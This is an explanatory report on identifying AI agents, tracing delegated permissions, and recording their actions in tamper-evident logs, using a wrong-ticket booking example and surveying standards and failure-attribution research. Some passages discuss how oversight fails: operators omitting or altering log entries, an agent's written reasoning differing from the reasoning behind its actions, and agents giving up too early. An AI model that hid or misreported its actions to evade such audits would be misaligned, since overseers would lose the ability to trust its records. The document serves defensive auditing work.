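Naming every agent in a chain of delegation is of limited use if each one can do anything the user can. Otsuka and colleagues and the OpenID Foundation both want each step to narrow the permission, so that an assistant that may book flights can pass on permission to book one flight, but not to read the user's email. Token exchange makes this possible, but the login service still has to refuse requests for too much permission.

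The permission also has to be specific, because "book-flight" would cover a business-class ticket. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can express terms such as "one economy ticket, at most €300, refundable". If each exchange preserved those terms, the airline could refuse to sell the wrong ticket, and the user would later have evidence of the limit. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, are meant to carry such terms through a whole series of calls. But someone still has to turn the user's request for a "cheap" ticket into a €300 limit. If the assistant sets the wrong limit, every later token will carry it.

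The alternative is to ask the user to approve each purchase. This ties the action directly to a person and works for someone who buys a few tickets a year. When an agent asks hundreds of times a day, however, people begin to click "allow" without reading. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send so many login prompts that the victim finally accepts one. An approval given without reading is poor evidence that the person agreed to the purchase. The OpenID Foundation prefers rules that people set in advance and the login service enforces. The agent then pauses for approval only under conditions the user has chosen.

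### What should the identifier name?

In the tokens above, "assistant-77" could mean several things, and each is useful for a different purpose.

| The identifier names | It helps to | It cannot distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Find every agent affected by a flaw in the model | The companies and users running it |
| A product | Find the supplier | Customers who set it up differently |
| A configured agent, with its instructions and tools | Find a bad instruction or an excessive permission | Copies running at the same time |
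| One running copy | Match a purchase to a particular log and user | Nothing at the levels above, if it links to them |

Otsuka and colleagues similarly distinguish model, agent and workload identity, and treat delegated authority as a fourth kind that any of the others can carry. The OpenID Foundation lists five kinds: the code, the running instance, its context, the credential holder, and the subject the agent acts for. The context includes the agent's instructions, such as to find the lowest fare or to sell upgrades.

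In the case of the wrong ticket, the most useful identifier is that of the running copy, provided that someone can look up its configuration, its model and the firm that deployed it. The deployer has to keep a record of these details after the agent stops running, because a copy may run for four minutes and the complaint may arrive six weeks later. Many companies probably already have more identifiers than anyone could manage by hand. An analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which Otsuka and colleagues cite, found 144 for every human identity, counting ordinary software accounts as well as agents.

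SpruceID, a company that sells identity software, proposed to NIST that an agent have a lasting identity tied to its organisation, but temporary permissions specific to a task. This seems sensible for an agent that a firm runs for months. But a subagent that exists for one web search may not need a lasting identity of its own, as long as the record shows which agent created it.

### Subagents, copies and updates

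Subagents are the easiest of these cases. A subagent can get its own credential with narrower permissions and a link to its parent, as in the nested token. If it inherits the parent's credential instead, the log doesn't show which of the two acted. The same problem arises when a person shares a password with an agent.

Copying is a harder problem, because someone who copies an agent's files along with its private key has two agents that look the same to everyone else. Otsuka and colleagues say that only hardware can prevent this. If the key is stored in a security chip it can't be extracted from, a copy on another machine has to obtain a new credential, and the issuer can ask who is running it. Short-lived credentials also help, because the copy soon has to renew them. But operators often deliberately give every copy of a service the same name so that they can add more when demand rises.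 They then need to log a serial number or key for each copy to tell later which one acted.

A fork, meaning a copy that someone else changes, needs a new identifier because it has a different deployer. Suppose a rival agency copies the booking agent's instructions and runs them on the same public model. The original agency shouldn't be responsible for what the rival's version does, but a record of their common origin would help if both versions had the same fault.

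Merging two agents, for example by combining their memories and tools, can leave the new agent with both sets of credentials. It may then be able to do things that no one authorised a single agent to do. The OpenID Foundation describes this risk for an agent that can impersonate both an email agent and a finance agent. A safer approach would be to cancel both old credentials, issue a new one, and record which agents were merged so that their earlier actions stay traceable.

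One agent can also serve many principals. The OpenID Foundation gives the example of an assistant in a chat channel with twelve members who have different permissions. The assistant might use only the permissions that all twelve share, or any permission that at least one of them has. In the second case, if one member is the finance director, the other eleven could use the director's permissions through the assistant. OAuth assumes that a single person grants access, so it doesn't specify which permissions the assistant should use. For traceability, the agent should at least log which member made each request.

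Agents are updated often, and the Foundation lists whether an updated agent keeps its identity as an unresolved question. If every edit to the instructions produced a new identifier, counterparties could not build a history with an agent, and a banned agent could return after a trivial edit. If the identifier never changed, a safety test of last year's model might seem to apply to this year's. The obvious compromise is a stable identifier with a version number, where a change of model or tools cancels any certificate issued for the old version. But an agent with persistent memory can change without an update, and the version number would not show this.

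### Binding, certificates and registries

Chan and colleagues distinguish identity binding from certification and agent IDs. Identity binding links an agent to a legally responsible person or company. Certification provides assurance about the agent's properties, such as which tools it can use, what data it collects and how much autonomy it is allowed. An agent ID identifies one instance of an agent and holds or links to this information.

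They compare identity binding to car number plates. The authorities can use a plate to look up the car's owner, though it means little to other drivers. The comparison also shows why the three need to be separate, because a plate doesn't show whether the car has passed its inspection, and a recent inspection doesn't help anyone find a driver who left the scene. In the wrong-ticket example, the user might have learned from a certification that the agency's agent could buy tickets without approval.

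Attaching the owner's identity to an agent's messages has practical problems. Chan and colleagues note that others can strip metadata and may be able to remove watermarks, and that many online services know their users only by a pseudonym. They add that no comparable system exists for dealings between agents, or for parties other than users, such as an insurer that has taken on some responsibility.

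A registry keeps the link in a central place instead. Proposals differ mainly in who runs it and who can look things up:

- Within a company, the OpenID Foundation wants every agent registered inside the organisation's own "trust boundary", so that the company can set rules, manage credentials and audit the results. NIST says many vendors are building registries of this kind.
- Across a government, the need is similar but the scale is larger. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August 2026 that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing agents' identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).
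- For the public, the registry that Hadfield and colleagues proposed would connect each agent to a legally responsible person, who could remain pseudonymous to everyone else.

A company's registry would help it investigate its own agents, but the user with the wrong ticket could not consult it. A public registry could help that user if the agent's entry was correct and up to date. It would have to verify the details it was given, because if it accepted any name and email address, it would mostly identify operators who had registered honestly.

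### Who vouches for the link?

Every system described so far relies on someone to vouch for an identity. With SPIFFE, a company vouches for its own programs. This is enough for the company's own investigations, but it gives the airline only the agency's statement about itself. With OAuth, the login service vouches for the user and the agent. An ordinary web certificate usually shows only that its holder controls a web address, which may not lead to a company with an office and the money to pay a claim.

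Firms in one industry could agree on an organization they all trust. Under OpenID Federation, a standard for this purpose, a travel trade association might sign statements about its member agencies, and each agency would sign statements about its AI agents. An airline would check each signature from the agent's statement up to the association, so it would not need a separate agreement with each agency. If any signature failed, the airline should refuse the agent rather than fall back on an old list.

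The OpenID Foundation, which publishes the standard, points to cable modems as evidence that such systems work at scale. Modem makers and network operators issue certificates to devices, the modems check that new software has a valid signature before running it, and operators can cancel or replace keys across a whole fleet. The example is encouraging about the technology, but a cable operator owns the network and can refuse to connect a modem without a certificate, and no one has that power over agents on the open internet. Large websites and payment networks come closest, as they can require agents to sign their requests or present special payment credentials.

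Otsuka and colleagues find that current products for agent identity use incompatible credential formats, sources of trust and rules for delegation. An agent might therefore need several identities to deal with different counterparties, much as grocery manufacturers feared their products would need several codes.

### Cancelling a credential

When the user discovers the business-class ticket, the first step is to stop the assistant from buying another. The login service can stop issuing it new tokens and cancel the longer-lasting "refresh token" that the assistant uses to obtain them, while the user's own account keeps working.

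Tokens already in use are a bigger problem. If the agency checks only the signature and the expiry time, it will accept the assistant's token until the ten minutes are up. It can prevent this by checking the token with the login service on every request, which adds some delay, or by subscribing to notices of cancelled credentials. The token that the agency's agent obtained for the airline may also stay valid, because under token exchange, cancelling the earlier token does not automatically cancel the later one.

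Short token lifetimes limit the damage if any of this fails. The OpenID Foundation recommends that tokens for most agent tasks expire within minutes. Its members have found working systems that stored tokens valid for four months, which leaves plenty of time for a thief or a forgotten agent to use them. Abandoned agents are a particular concern because they may still have a refresh token and permission to act after finishing their job.

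Cancelling an identifier only affects the future, and the user still has the ticket. The issuer should also keep the old identifier on file and never give it to another agent, or investigators may later blame the wrong agent.

### Where NIST's project stands

NIST has begun work on applying identity standards to agents but has not yet demonstrated a system. In a February 2026 NIST concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked many of the questions above, including whether an agent's identity should outlast a single task, whether to tie it to hardware or to an organisation, and how to issue and revoke the agent's keys. They proposed building example systems from commercially available products in a NIST laboratory and publishing a practical guide based on the results.

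Comments on the paper closed on 2 April 2026. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk scheduled for 10 November. The August post on shared passwords drew on those comments. On 27 October NIST published a second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Booth and three colleagues. Galluzzo's description still calls the demonstration project "planned".

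In September, NIST (2026) released final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines are for government agencies and cloud providers, and cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. They apply to tokens in general, so an agency could use them to shorten the life of an agent's token, but they don't cover how to name the agent.

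The planned project will at first cover only agents inside an enterprise. The concept paper suggests using them to help staff with everyday work, analyse security information and develop software. Booth and colleagues exclude external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages could include public-facing agents and those run by individuals. Starting with enterprises is reasonable because an employer controls both the agents and the systems they access, and can require separate credentials.

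The project would not cover the case of the wrong ticket. It could help the booking agency keep track of its own agent, but not of an outside assistant that logs in with a customer's password. NIST acknowledges that consumer agents are harder to handle because a business has little control over them and may not be able to tell them from people. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is in the early stages of exploring how to give agents credentials tied to their users. NIST expects people to keep sharing their passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

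## How can an agent's actions be recorded so that others can trust the record?

After the booking agency's agent buys the wrong ticket, the agency's log will probably contain a line like this:

```
10:01:09  agency-agent-5  POST /tickets  200 OK  EUR 1180
```

The line gives the time, the account, the request, the result and the price, possibly all accurately. An ordinary action log consists of thousands of such lines. They are good evidence that a purchase took place but don't help much in deciding whether it should have. The line leaves out what the user asked for, any approval and the delegation chain, omissions that Kühlewind and Birkholz criticize in traditional logs. It also leaves out the input the model received before it chose a fare, such as the list of available seats and the agency's instructions.

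Most of this information exists, but it is hard to put together. The user's app has the request, the login service has the permission, and the airline has the fares it offered. Kühlewind (2026) argues in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for a standards meeting, that system logs, tracing tools and authorisation systems each record part of what happened, but that there is no common way to match those parts across companies.

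### A fuller log

One remedy is to log more. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common file format for what an agent did during a session. It has six kinds of entry: the user's messages, the model's replies, tool calls, tool results, the model's written reasoning, and system events. Each entry can include a time, an identifier and a link to the entry it followed. The file can also name the model and the version of the code.

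In this format, the agency's log would contain the fare list as a tool result, followed by the tool call that bought the ticket, so an investigator could see whether the economy seat was on the list. But the six kinds of entry may not cover everything the model received. If the agency's software removes the user's price limit before it calls the model, the investigator needs the exact text sent to the model, which a transcript of the conversation may not include.

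Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent's visible reasoning might differ from the reasoning that produced its actions. A log entry such as "business class is the best value" is therefore a reliable record of what the model wrote, but weak evidence of why it chose that fare.

Birkholz and colleagues also want a signed file to assure readers that the recorded conversation is the one that took place. A signature alone can't do this, because it only lets the user check that nobody has changed the file since the agency signed it. The agency could have deleted an awkward entry before signing. To catch that, the user needs a record that the agency didn't write.

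### Separate records with a shared label

Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore propose that each participant record its own part. The user's software records requests and approvals. Each agent records what it did and what authority it passed on. The outside service, here the airline, records the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reported. They reason that an agent's record of its own actions can be useful but can't give a third party conclusive proof, because the agent's operator could dispute it later.

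Unless the records share some information, an auditor would have to guess from times and prices which ones belong together. Every message in the chain therefore carries a small "audit context", either in the headers of a web request or inside an access token. It includes a trace identifier for the whole task, the identifier of the preceding event, the name of the acting agent, and the party it acts for. Each participant copies these into its own records.

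The draft has four types of record:

- An interaction record contains a prompt, reply, approval or refusal.
- An action record describes a call to a tool or service, at the point where it took effect.
- A delegation record gives the authority that one party passed to another, with its limits.
- An authorisation transition record gives a change in permission, such as a new approval or an expiry.

Permission changes get their own type because an agent's authority can change while it works. A purchase at 10:05 might be allowed only because the user approved a higher price at 10:03. An auditor who has all the transitions in order can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

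The agency's delegation record for the wrong ticket might look like this. The layout is adapted from Kühlewind and Birkholz's samples, whose field names are still placeholders.

```
{
  "event_id": "del-2",
  "trace_id": "trip-58",
  "parent_id": "del-1",
  "timestamp": "2026-05-14T10:01:07Z",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": "agency-agent-5",
  "delegatee": "airline-agent-9",
  "scope": ["buy-ticket"],
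  "constraints": { "tickets": 1, "route": "Paris-Lisbon" }
}
```

### Finding where the limit disappeared

Suppose that the user had approved a limit of €300, and that the agency bought the ticket through its own account with the airline, so no token carried the limit that far. The full set of records, all labelled trip-58, could be:

| Record | Follows | Made by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| int-1 | – | User's app | The user asks for a cheap flight from Paris to Lisbon |
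| auth-1 | int-1 | Login service | The user permits one refundable economy ticket, at most €300 |
| del-1 | auth-1 | assistant-77 | Asks agency-agent-5 for one refundable economy ticket, at most €300 |
| del-2 | del-1 | agency-agent-5 | Asks airline-agent-9 for one ticket |
| act-1 | del-2 | Airline | Offers refundable economy at €240 and non-refundable business at €1,180 |
| act-2 | act-1 | Airline | Sells business at €1,180 on the order of agency-agent-5 |

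An auditor could join them as follows:

1. Collect every record labelled trip-58 and put them in order, using the "follows" column. If a record follows one that nobody can produce, something is missing.
2. Work out what permission was in force at the time of the sale. Only auth-1 changed it, so the limit was still €300.
3. Compare the sale with the permission. The ticket was in the wrong class, too expensive and non-refundable.
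4. Go back along the delegations until the limit reappears. It is in del-1 but not in del-2, so it disappeared at the agency.
5. Check this against a record the agency didn't make. The airline's list shows that a suitable seat was on sale for €240, and that the agency's agent ordered the other one.

The user can now take the complaint to the agency. If del-1 had contained no price limit, the complaint would instead be about the user's own assistant, which would have lost the limit. If the airline had offered only business class, the agency's agent should have declined to buy. If a later record showed the user approving €1,180, there might be no complaint.

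Joining the records is harder when they conflict. The agency might produce a version of del-1 with no limit and claim that it received that version. If the assistant signed its request, the agency can't alter the text without invalidating the signature, but it can still deny that the request arrived. To prove that it did, the assistant would need a signed acknowledgement from the agency. A traveller who regrets a purchase might also add "cheap" to the original request afterwards. The login service's record helps here because the traveller can't edit it.

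Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design for separate records does not help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude. They also allow each agent to store its own records and send copies to the agent it deals with. This would be simpler to run than an independent store, but it would require more trust in the companies.

### Sealing a log with hashes

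The agency might also change its log after the user complains. Software can make such changes detectable with hashes. A hash function turns any record into a short number, called a hash, and even a tiny change to the record gives a different hash. A hash chain includes each record's hash in the calculation of the next record's hash.

A simplified version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the new record, and keeps the last three digits. The starting fingerprint is zero. Suppose the agency's log has three entries, and the agency later changes the limit it received from €300 to €1,200 to make the purchase look permitted.

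| Entry | Original amount | Fingerprint | Altered amount | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price limit received | 300 | 300 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Cheapest fare offered | 240 | 340 | 240 | 640 |
| Fare bought | 1,180 | 560 | 1,180 | 660 |

Changing the first entry changed every fingerprint after it, including the last. The toy function would be easy to cheat because many sets of amounts give the same final fingerprint, 560. A real function such as SHA-256 produces a 256-bit number and is designed to make it infeasible to find two records with the same number.

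The chain is no use if the agency keeps the only copy, because it can recalculate everything and present 660 as the original result. Someone else must have received 560 before the dispute began. For example, the agency could send its latest fingerprint to an outside service every minute. It could then rewrite only the entries made since the last message without being detected.

Hash chains are slow to check when the log is long. An outsider who holds only the latest fingerprint of a log with 1,048,576 records has to work through the whole chain to check the first record. A Merkle tree, which arranges the hashes in pairs, makes the check much faster.

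Suppose a log has eight records, A to H. The operator hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs to get AB, CD, EF and GH. Hashing those in pairs gives ABCD and EFGH, and hashing these together gives a single number called the root. To prove that record C is in the log, the operator supplies only the three hashes D, AB and EFGH. The user hashes record C and combines the result with D to get CD, then with AB to get ABCD, then with EFGH to get the root. If the result matches the root the operator published earlier, C was in the log.

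Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, so a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records is reduced to a single hash after 20 rounds. The proof needs one hash from each round, or 20 in total. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 640 bytes. The proof for a log twice as long would need 21 hashes.

Transparency logs commonly use trees of this kind. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose registering important records in such a log before they leave the system that made them, or as soon as the network allows. The log returns a signed receipt that anyone can later use to check that the record existed in that form when the log registered it.

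The log's operator could still cheat by showing one root to the user and another to the agency. Transparency logs are meant to prevent this, but the protection depends on outsiders comparing the roots they receive. Kühlewind and Birkholz advise anyone worried about a dishonest operator to register records in several logs and check that the logs agree.

To keep the contents private, the agency can register only a hash of its record and keep the conversation in private storage. If the record is short and predictable, however, an outsider could hash likely versions until one matched, so the agency should add a long random number to the record before hashing it. The registration still reveals that something took place at that time.

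### What a sealed log cannot prove

Neither a hash chain nor a Merkle tree can prove that the agency recorded every action. If its agent made four calls to the airline and the agency logged three, the tree for those three is still valid. Numbering the entries helps only if the numbers come from something the agency can't control, since otherwise it can number the three logged calls 1, 2 and 3.

Another party's records are the main protection against omissions. The airline's log would contain the fourth call, under the same trace identifier. But if the agent used a tool on the agency's own computer, there may be no other party to record the call.

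The proof also doesn't show that a recorded statement is true. Suppose the agency's agent writes "customer accepted business class" and registers this at 10:01. The 20 hashes prove that the statement is in the log, and the receipt proves that the agency didn't invent it after the complaint. This is useful because a false record made before anyone knew there would be a dispute is less likely to be a deliberate lie. But the agent may still have made up the customer's acceptance.

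### Attesting what software ran

People may doubt a record because they doubt the software that made it. The agency might say that its booking agent always enforces price limits, while running a version that doesn't. Attestation can provide evidence of which version is running, using a statement signed by the computer's hardware.

Remote attestation typically works like this:

1. A processor with the necessary features computes a hash of the software as it loads.
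2. The processor signs this hash with a secret key that is protected by the hardware. It includes a random number from the party asking for the evidence, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. A verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, and compares the hash with that of the approved software.
4. The airline, the user or an auditor receives the verifier's answer and decides whether to rely on it.

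TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) applies this to AI agents. Poireault (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* that the security company OPAQUE developed TRACE with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open software projects, took over its governance in August 2026.

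A TRACE record links the computing environment, the software that ran, the policies in force, the sensitivity of the data and the tools the agent used. TRACE takes its format and verification roles from existing internet standards, and it can anchor the result in a transparency log. It also uses an AMD feature that encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud service's administrators can't read it. With such a record, the agency could show that its approved booking software was running at 10:01 with the price-limit policy switched on.

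Attestation can establish that a certain program ran and produced a certain record. According to Poireault, OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said that if TRACE became widespread, people could limit what agents may do and "prove what they actually did". The claim about proof is too strong, because an approved program can still misread "cheap" and produce a record with a valid signature. If the program sends its questions to a model on another company's servers, attesting the agency's machine also doesn't establish which model answered. Attestation itself depends on the chip maker being honest and the chip's key staying secret.

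An agency could also use attestation to hide a bad design. If the approved version of its software ranks fares by the agency's commission, the hardware will correctly confirm that this version ran, so somebody still has to inspect the software that the hash identifies.

Poireault reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE's reference library in its first ten weeks. This indicates interest from developers, but automated systems often download the same library repeatedly, so the download count is a poor measure of how many agents produce TRACE records. The number of auditors, merchants or insurers that ask for TRACE records would be more informative.

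### Tracing what went into a decision

An investigator can easily follow the sequence of an agent's actions in a chronological log, but will find it harder to tell what each action depended on. For example, the agency's agent might read forty web pages, call a model six times and then buy a ticket. To find out which pages affected the purchase, the investigator needs a provenance record, which software can store as a graph.

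PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides a general vocabulary for such graphs. It distinguishes "entities", such as a file or a fare list, from "activities", such as a calculation or a purchase. An "agent" in PROV is any person, organisation or program with responsibility for something. Links show which entities each activity used and produced.

Souza and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend this vocabulary to AI agents, with prompts, model calls, responses and tool use. They are concerned about agents passing mistakes to one another, when one agent's wrong output becomes another's input. For the wrong ticket, part of the graph could be:

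```
ticket           came from   purchase
purchase         used        fare choice
fare choice      came from   model call 6
model call 6     used        fare list, ranking instructions
```

Reading down from the ticket, an investigator finds everything the model received before it chose the fare. The user's price limit is absent, even though del-1 shows that it reached the agency. So the agency's software lost the limit before the model chose. With only the six shared records, the investigator could narrow the problem to the agency, but not to this step.

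An investigator can also follow the graph's links in the other direction, for example from an out-of-date fare list to every other booking that used it. An ordinary log might contain the same facts, but the investigator would have to search for them booking by booking.

In these graphs, "used" means only that the text was part of the model's input, not that it influenced the output. Souza and colleagues tested their system on scientific work that ran across local devices, cloud servers and supercomputers, where the operators all wanted accurate records. A dispute between three companies over a refund would be a harder test, because each company could omit links that hurt its case from its part of the graph.

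### The gap in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between AI applications and outside systems such as databases, calendars and booking services. A company could log its agents' actions at this interface, but Duraphe argues in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (September 2026) that MCP has no built-in standards for tracing and logging. Duraphe says the latest release of MCP improves access control by letting a company decide centrally which agents may use which systems. These controls don't show what an agent did once it had access, or who authorised it.

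The release, dated 28 July 2026, supports part of this criticism. It deprecates the protocol's "Logging" feature (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so new software shouldn't use it, though it will keep working for at least twelve months. This is less serious than it sounds, because the feature was never an independent record of what an agent had done. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, it sent log messages from a tool's server to the agent's software. Developers are to use either a program's ordinary error output or OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source system for monitoring software, instead.

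Duraphe's criticism is too broad on tracing. The release standardizes the names of the fields that carry trace information, which several tools already used informally. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's release candidate notes, a trace can now start in the user's application and follow a tool call through the MCP server to whatever systems that server contacts. A monitoring program can display the whole path as one tree. The final MCP changelog lists this as a minor change, but it may be one of the more useful ones for an investigator.

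MCP requests over the web now have to name the operation and the tool in their headers, and servers reject a request if the headers don't match its contents. A company can therefore log every tool call at a central gateway without reading the full messages. But MCP no longer has sessions, whose identifiers investigators could have used to group an agent's calls. They have to group the calls by trace or by some other label, such as a shopping basket number.

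Each request also includes the name and version of the software that sent it. In the project's example, these are "my-app" and 1.0, which identify a program but not the running copy or the user. The software supplies its own name, so a server shouldn't treat the name as proof of identity.

The trace fields make it possible to find all the steps of one task, which is the simplest part of the problem. Kühlewind and Birkholz think trace formats like this could be a starting point for their audit context, but would need additions for identity, delegation and permission. Under MCP, the operator also decides what to record about each step, how long to keep it, and whether to let anyone else see it. Two companies could both follow the protocol, but an auditor couldn't join their logs if one company discarded its traces after a day.

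### How far the IETF has got

In May 2026, Kühlewind first proposed that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) take up agent auditing. Kühlewind's email *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026) included a draft charter for a working group that would write the standards. The group would define what the records contain, extend existing protocols to carry the audit context, and publish advice on running such systems.

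An early objection concerned services that don't use OAuth, the delegation standard that much of the proposal relies on. Sweeney, an engineer at cred.ninja, asked for guidance on delegation chains in which one or more steps use cookies, API keys or custom session tokens. This gap is serious because when an assistant logs in with its user's credentials, the chain is wrong from the first step.

Kühlewind formally requested a session to discuss forming the group, with an expected audience of 100. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the request's public history includes no reason. But a session took place in November at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco. The agenda allowed 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of the group's scope and charter, and excluded presentations of specific solutions. The use cases came from consumer services, cloud computing in large companies, and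 the auditing of audio and text.

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) confirms that the session took place and raises a concern about recording intent. A record that someone looked at several airline websites reveals much less than their instructions to an agent, which might mention a medical condition or a job interview they are hiding from their employer. Flanagan doubts that everyone in a transaction needs such information. For instance, the airline needs to know the €300 limit but not the reason for the trip.

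As of early December 2026, the IETF does not appear to have published a decision on the working group. If it forms one, the group will still have to settle the record formats, the headers and the rules for redacting private information, which Kühlewind and Birkholz all list as future work. In the meantime, companies that want to link their agents' records have to agree on a format among themselves.

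## Can a good record show what caused a failure?

In the wrong-ticket case, an auditor with six linked records could find where the €300 limit disappeared. That case was easy because the user had set the limit in euros, the airline had a suitable seat on sale, and only one firm dropped the limit. In harder cases, a log may show what happened but not which step caused the harm. People who agree on the cause may still disagree about who should be held responsible.

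### Finding the faulty step

To measure how well logs reveal the cause of a failure, researchers have given AI models the logs of failed jobs and asked which agent made the decisive mistake, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When. It contains 184 failures by 127 teams of agents, which worked on real-world questions with tools such as a web browser. Software assembled all but one of these teams, each for a single question. The remaining team, Magentic-One, has five agents and was designed by hand. It accounts for 58 of the failures.

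Three experts labelled the failures. They defined a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and chose the earliest if there were several. The labelling took 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read the logs in three ways. These are its average scores over both kinds of team, with and without access to the right answer to the original question:

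| How the model read the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time, stopping at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choosing the half with the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time. A different method was best at identifying the step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero. All three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures overall. That helps an engineer decide what to fix first, but it is no basis for holding someone liable for a particular failure.

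### How far the scores have moved

By October 2026 the scores were much higher. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) used one model to turn each log into a graph of what each agent received and passed on. A second model worked backwards through the graph from the failure, checking each link against the log. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) also used a graph, but added a check on whether each agent had used its information properly. The table compares their results with those of the three original methods, all run without access to the right answer.

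| | Automatic teams: agent | Automatic teams: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best of three methods | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| Bakish and colleagues | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |

Better models explain part of the improvement. When Bakish and colleagues gave the whole log to Opus 5, an Anthropic model, it found the right step in 46.4% of the automatic teams' failures. GPT-4o, given the whole log in the same way, had found it in 13.5%. The graph and the second model added another nine percentage points.

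Better ways of reading the log explain another part, and most of that gain came early. Bakish and colleagues list a 2025 method called A2P, which also used GPT-4o and found the right step in 47.5% of the automatic teams' failures and 29.3% of Magentic-One's. RAFFLES, also from 2025, reached 51.6% on the automatic teams with a newer model. The best step scores of 2026 are less than four points above that.

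Small differences between the newer methods mean little. On Magentic-One, the gap between 29.3% and 31.0% is one log out of 58, and Guo and colleagues got the same 31.0% with the old method of repeatedly halving the log. The automatic teams' logs are at most ten steps long, and on Magentic-One's longer logs, both new methods still picked the wrong step more than two-thirds of the time.

Models are far better at finding errors that researchers planted. Guo and colleagues found the right step in 80.9% of Magentic-One runs with planted errors. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes single-agent runs from the same collection because finding the error in them is nearly a solved problem. A planted error is probably easier to spot because the rest of the run was sound, or at least not tampered with. A company investigating a real complaint can't be sure that the rest of the run was sound.

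A method can also score well without reading the log's contents. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that in some sets of customer-service logs, always naming the last step as the cause was right 67% to 96% of the time. But on Who&When, such rules are right at most about 16% of the time, so the progress there is real.

### When no single step is to blame

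The last step scored so well because of how the labels work. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures by agents serving simulated airline and shop customers, looking for the action after which success was no longer possible. They found one in only 66 cases (11%). In the others, the agent had stopped too early, for instance by handing the customer to a human when it could still have finished the job. By convention, the label in those cases marks the point where the agent gave up.

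The share depends heavily on the agent and the task. With the same model, it was 2% for the shop and 36% for the airline. With a different model handling telephone customers, it was 87%. An investigator therefore can't assume whether a failure has a decisive step.

Experts also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 289 logs to three experts, who worked separately and could mark as many steps as they liked. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. One expert might think that an agent should have searched the web before writing any code, while another sees nothing wrong with starting with the code.

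In and colleagues conclude that models had looked bad at this task largely because the tests allowed only one answer. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they used newer models as well as a more forgiving score. But the best single model still scored only 0.44 on Magentic-One's logs, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the experts' ranking. Random choice scored 0.13. The disagreement among the experts matters more for accountability. If the booking agency and the airline each hired one of them, each expert might honestly tell their client that the other firm was at fault.

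### Recording what the agent saw

Part of the difficulty is that many logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 new failures with complete records, including each agent's instructions, the messages and data it received, and the design of the system. They then hid parts of the record from the model doing the diagnosis:

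| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |

Better records help, and inputs made the largest difference, which is a good reason to keep the exact text that each model received. When a model with all the records could also rerun parts of the failed job, its score for finding the step that caused the failure rose from 30% to 33%, so it still named the wrong step in about two cases out of three.

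### Testing a cause by running it again

Suppose the agency's agent read an advertisement for business class just before it bought the ticket. The log can show that the advertisement came first, but not that it affected the purchase. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by only reading a finished log. It proposes that investigators restore the agent to the moment before the decision, change only the suspected cause, and let the agent continue.

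The model's answers vary, so the agency would run its agent from that moment perhaps twenty times with the advertisement and twenty times without it. If the agent bought business class eighteen times with the advertisement and twice without, the advertisement was probably a cause. If the counts were about equal, the agency should look for another cause.

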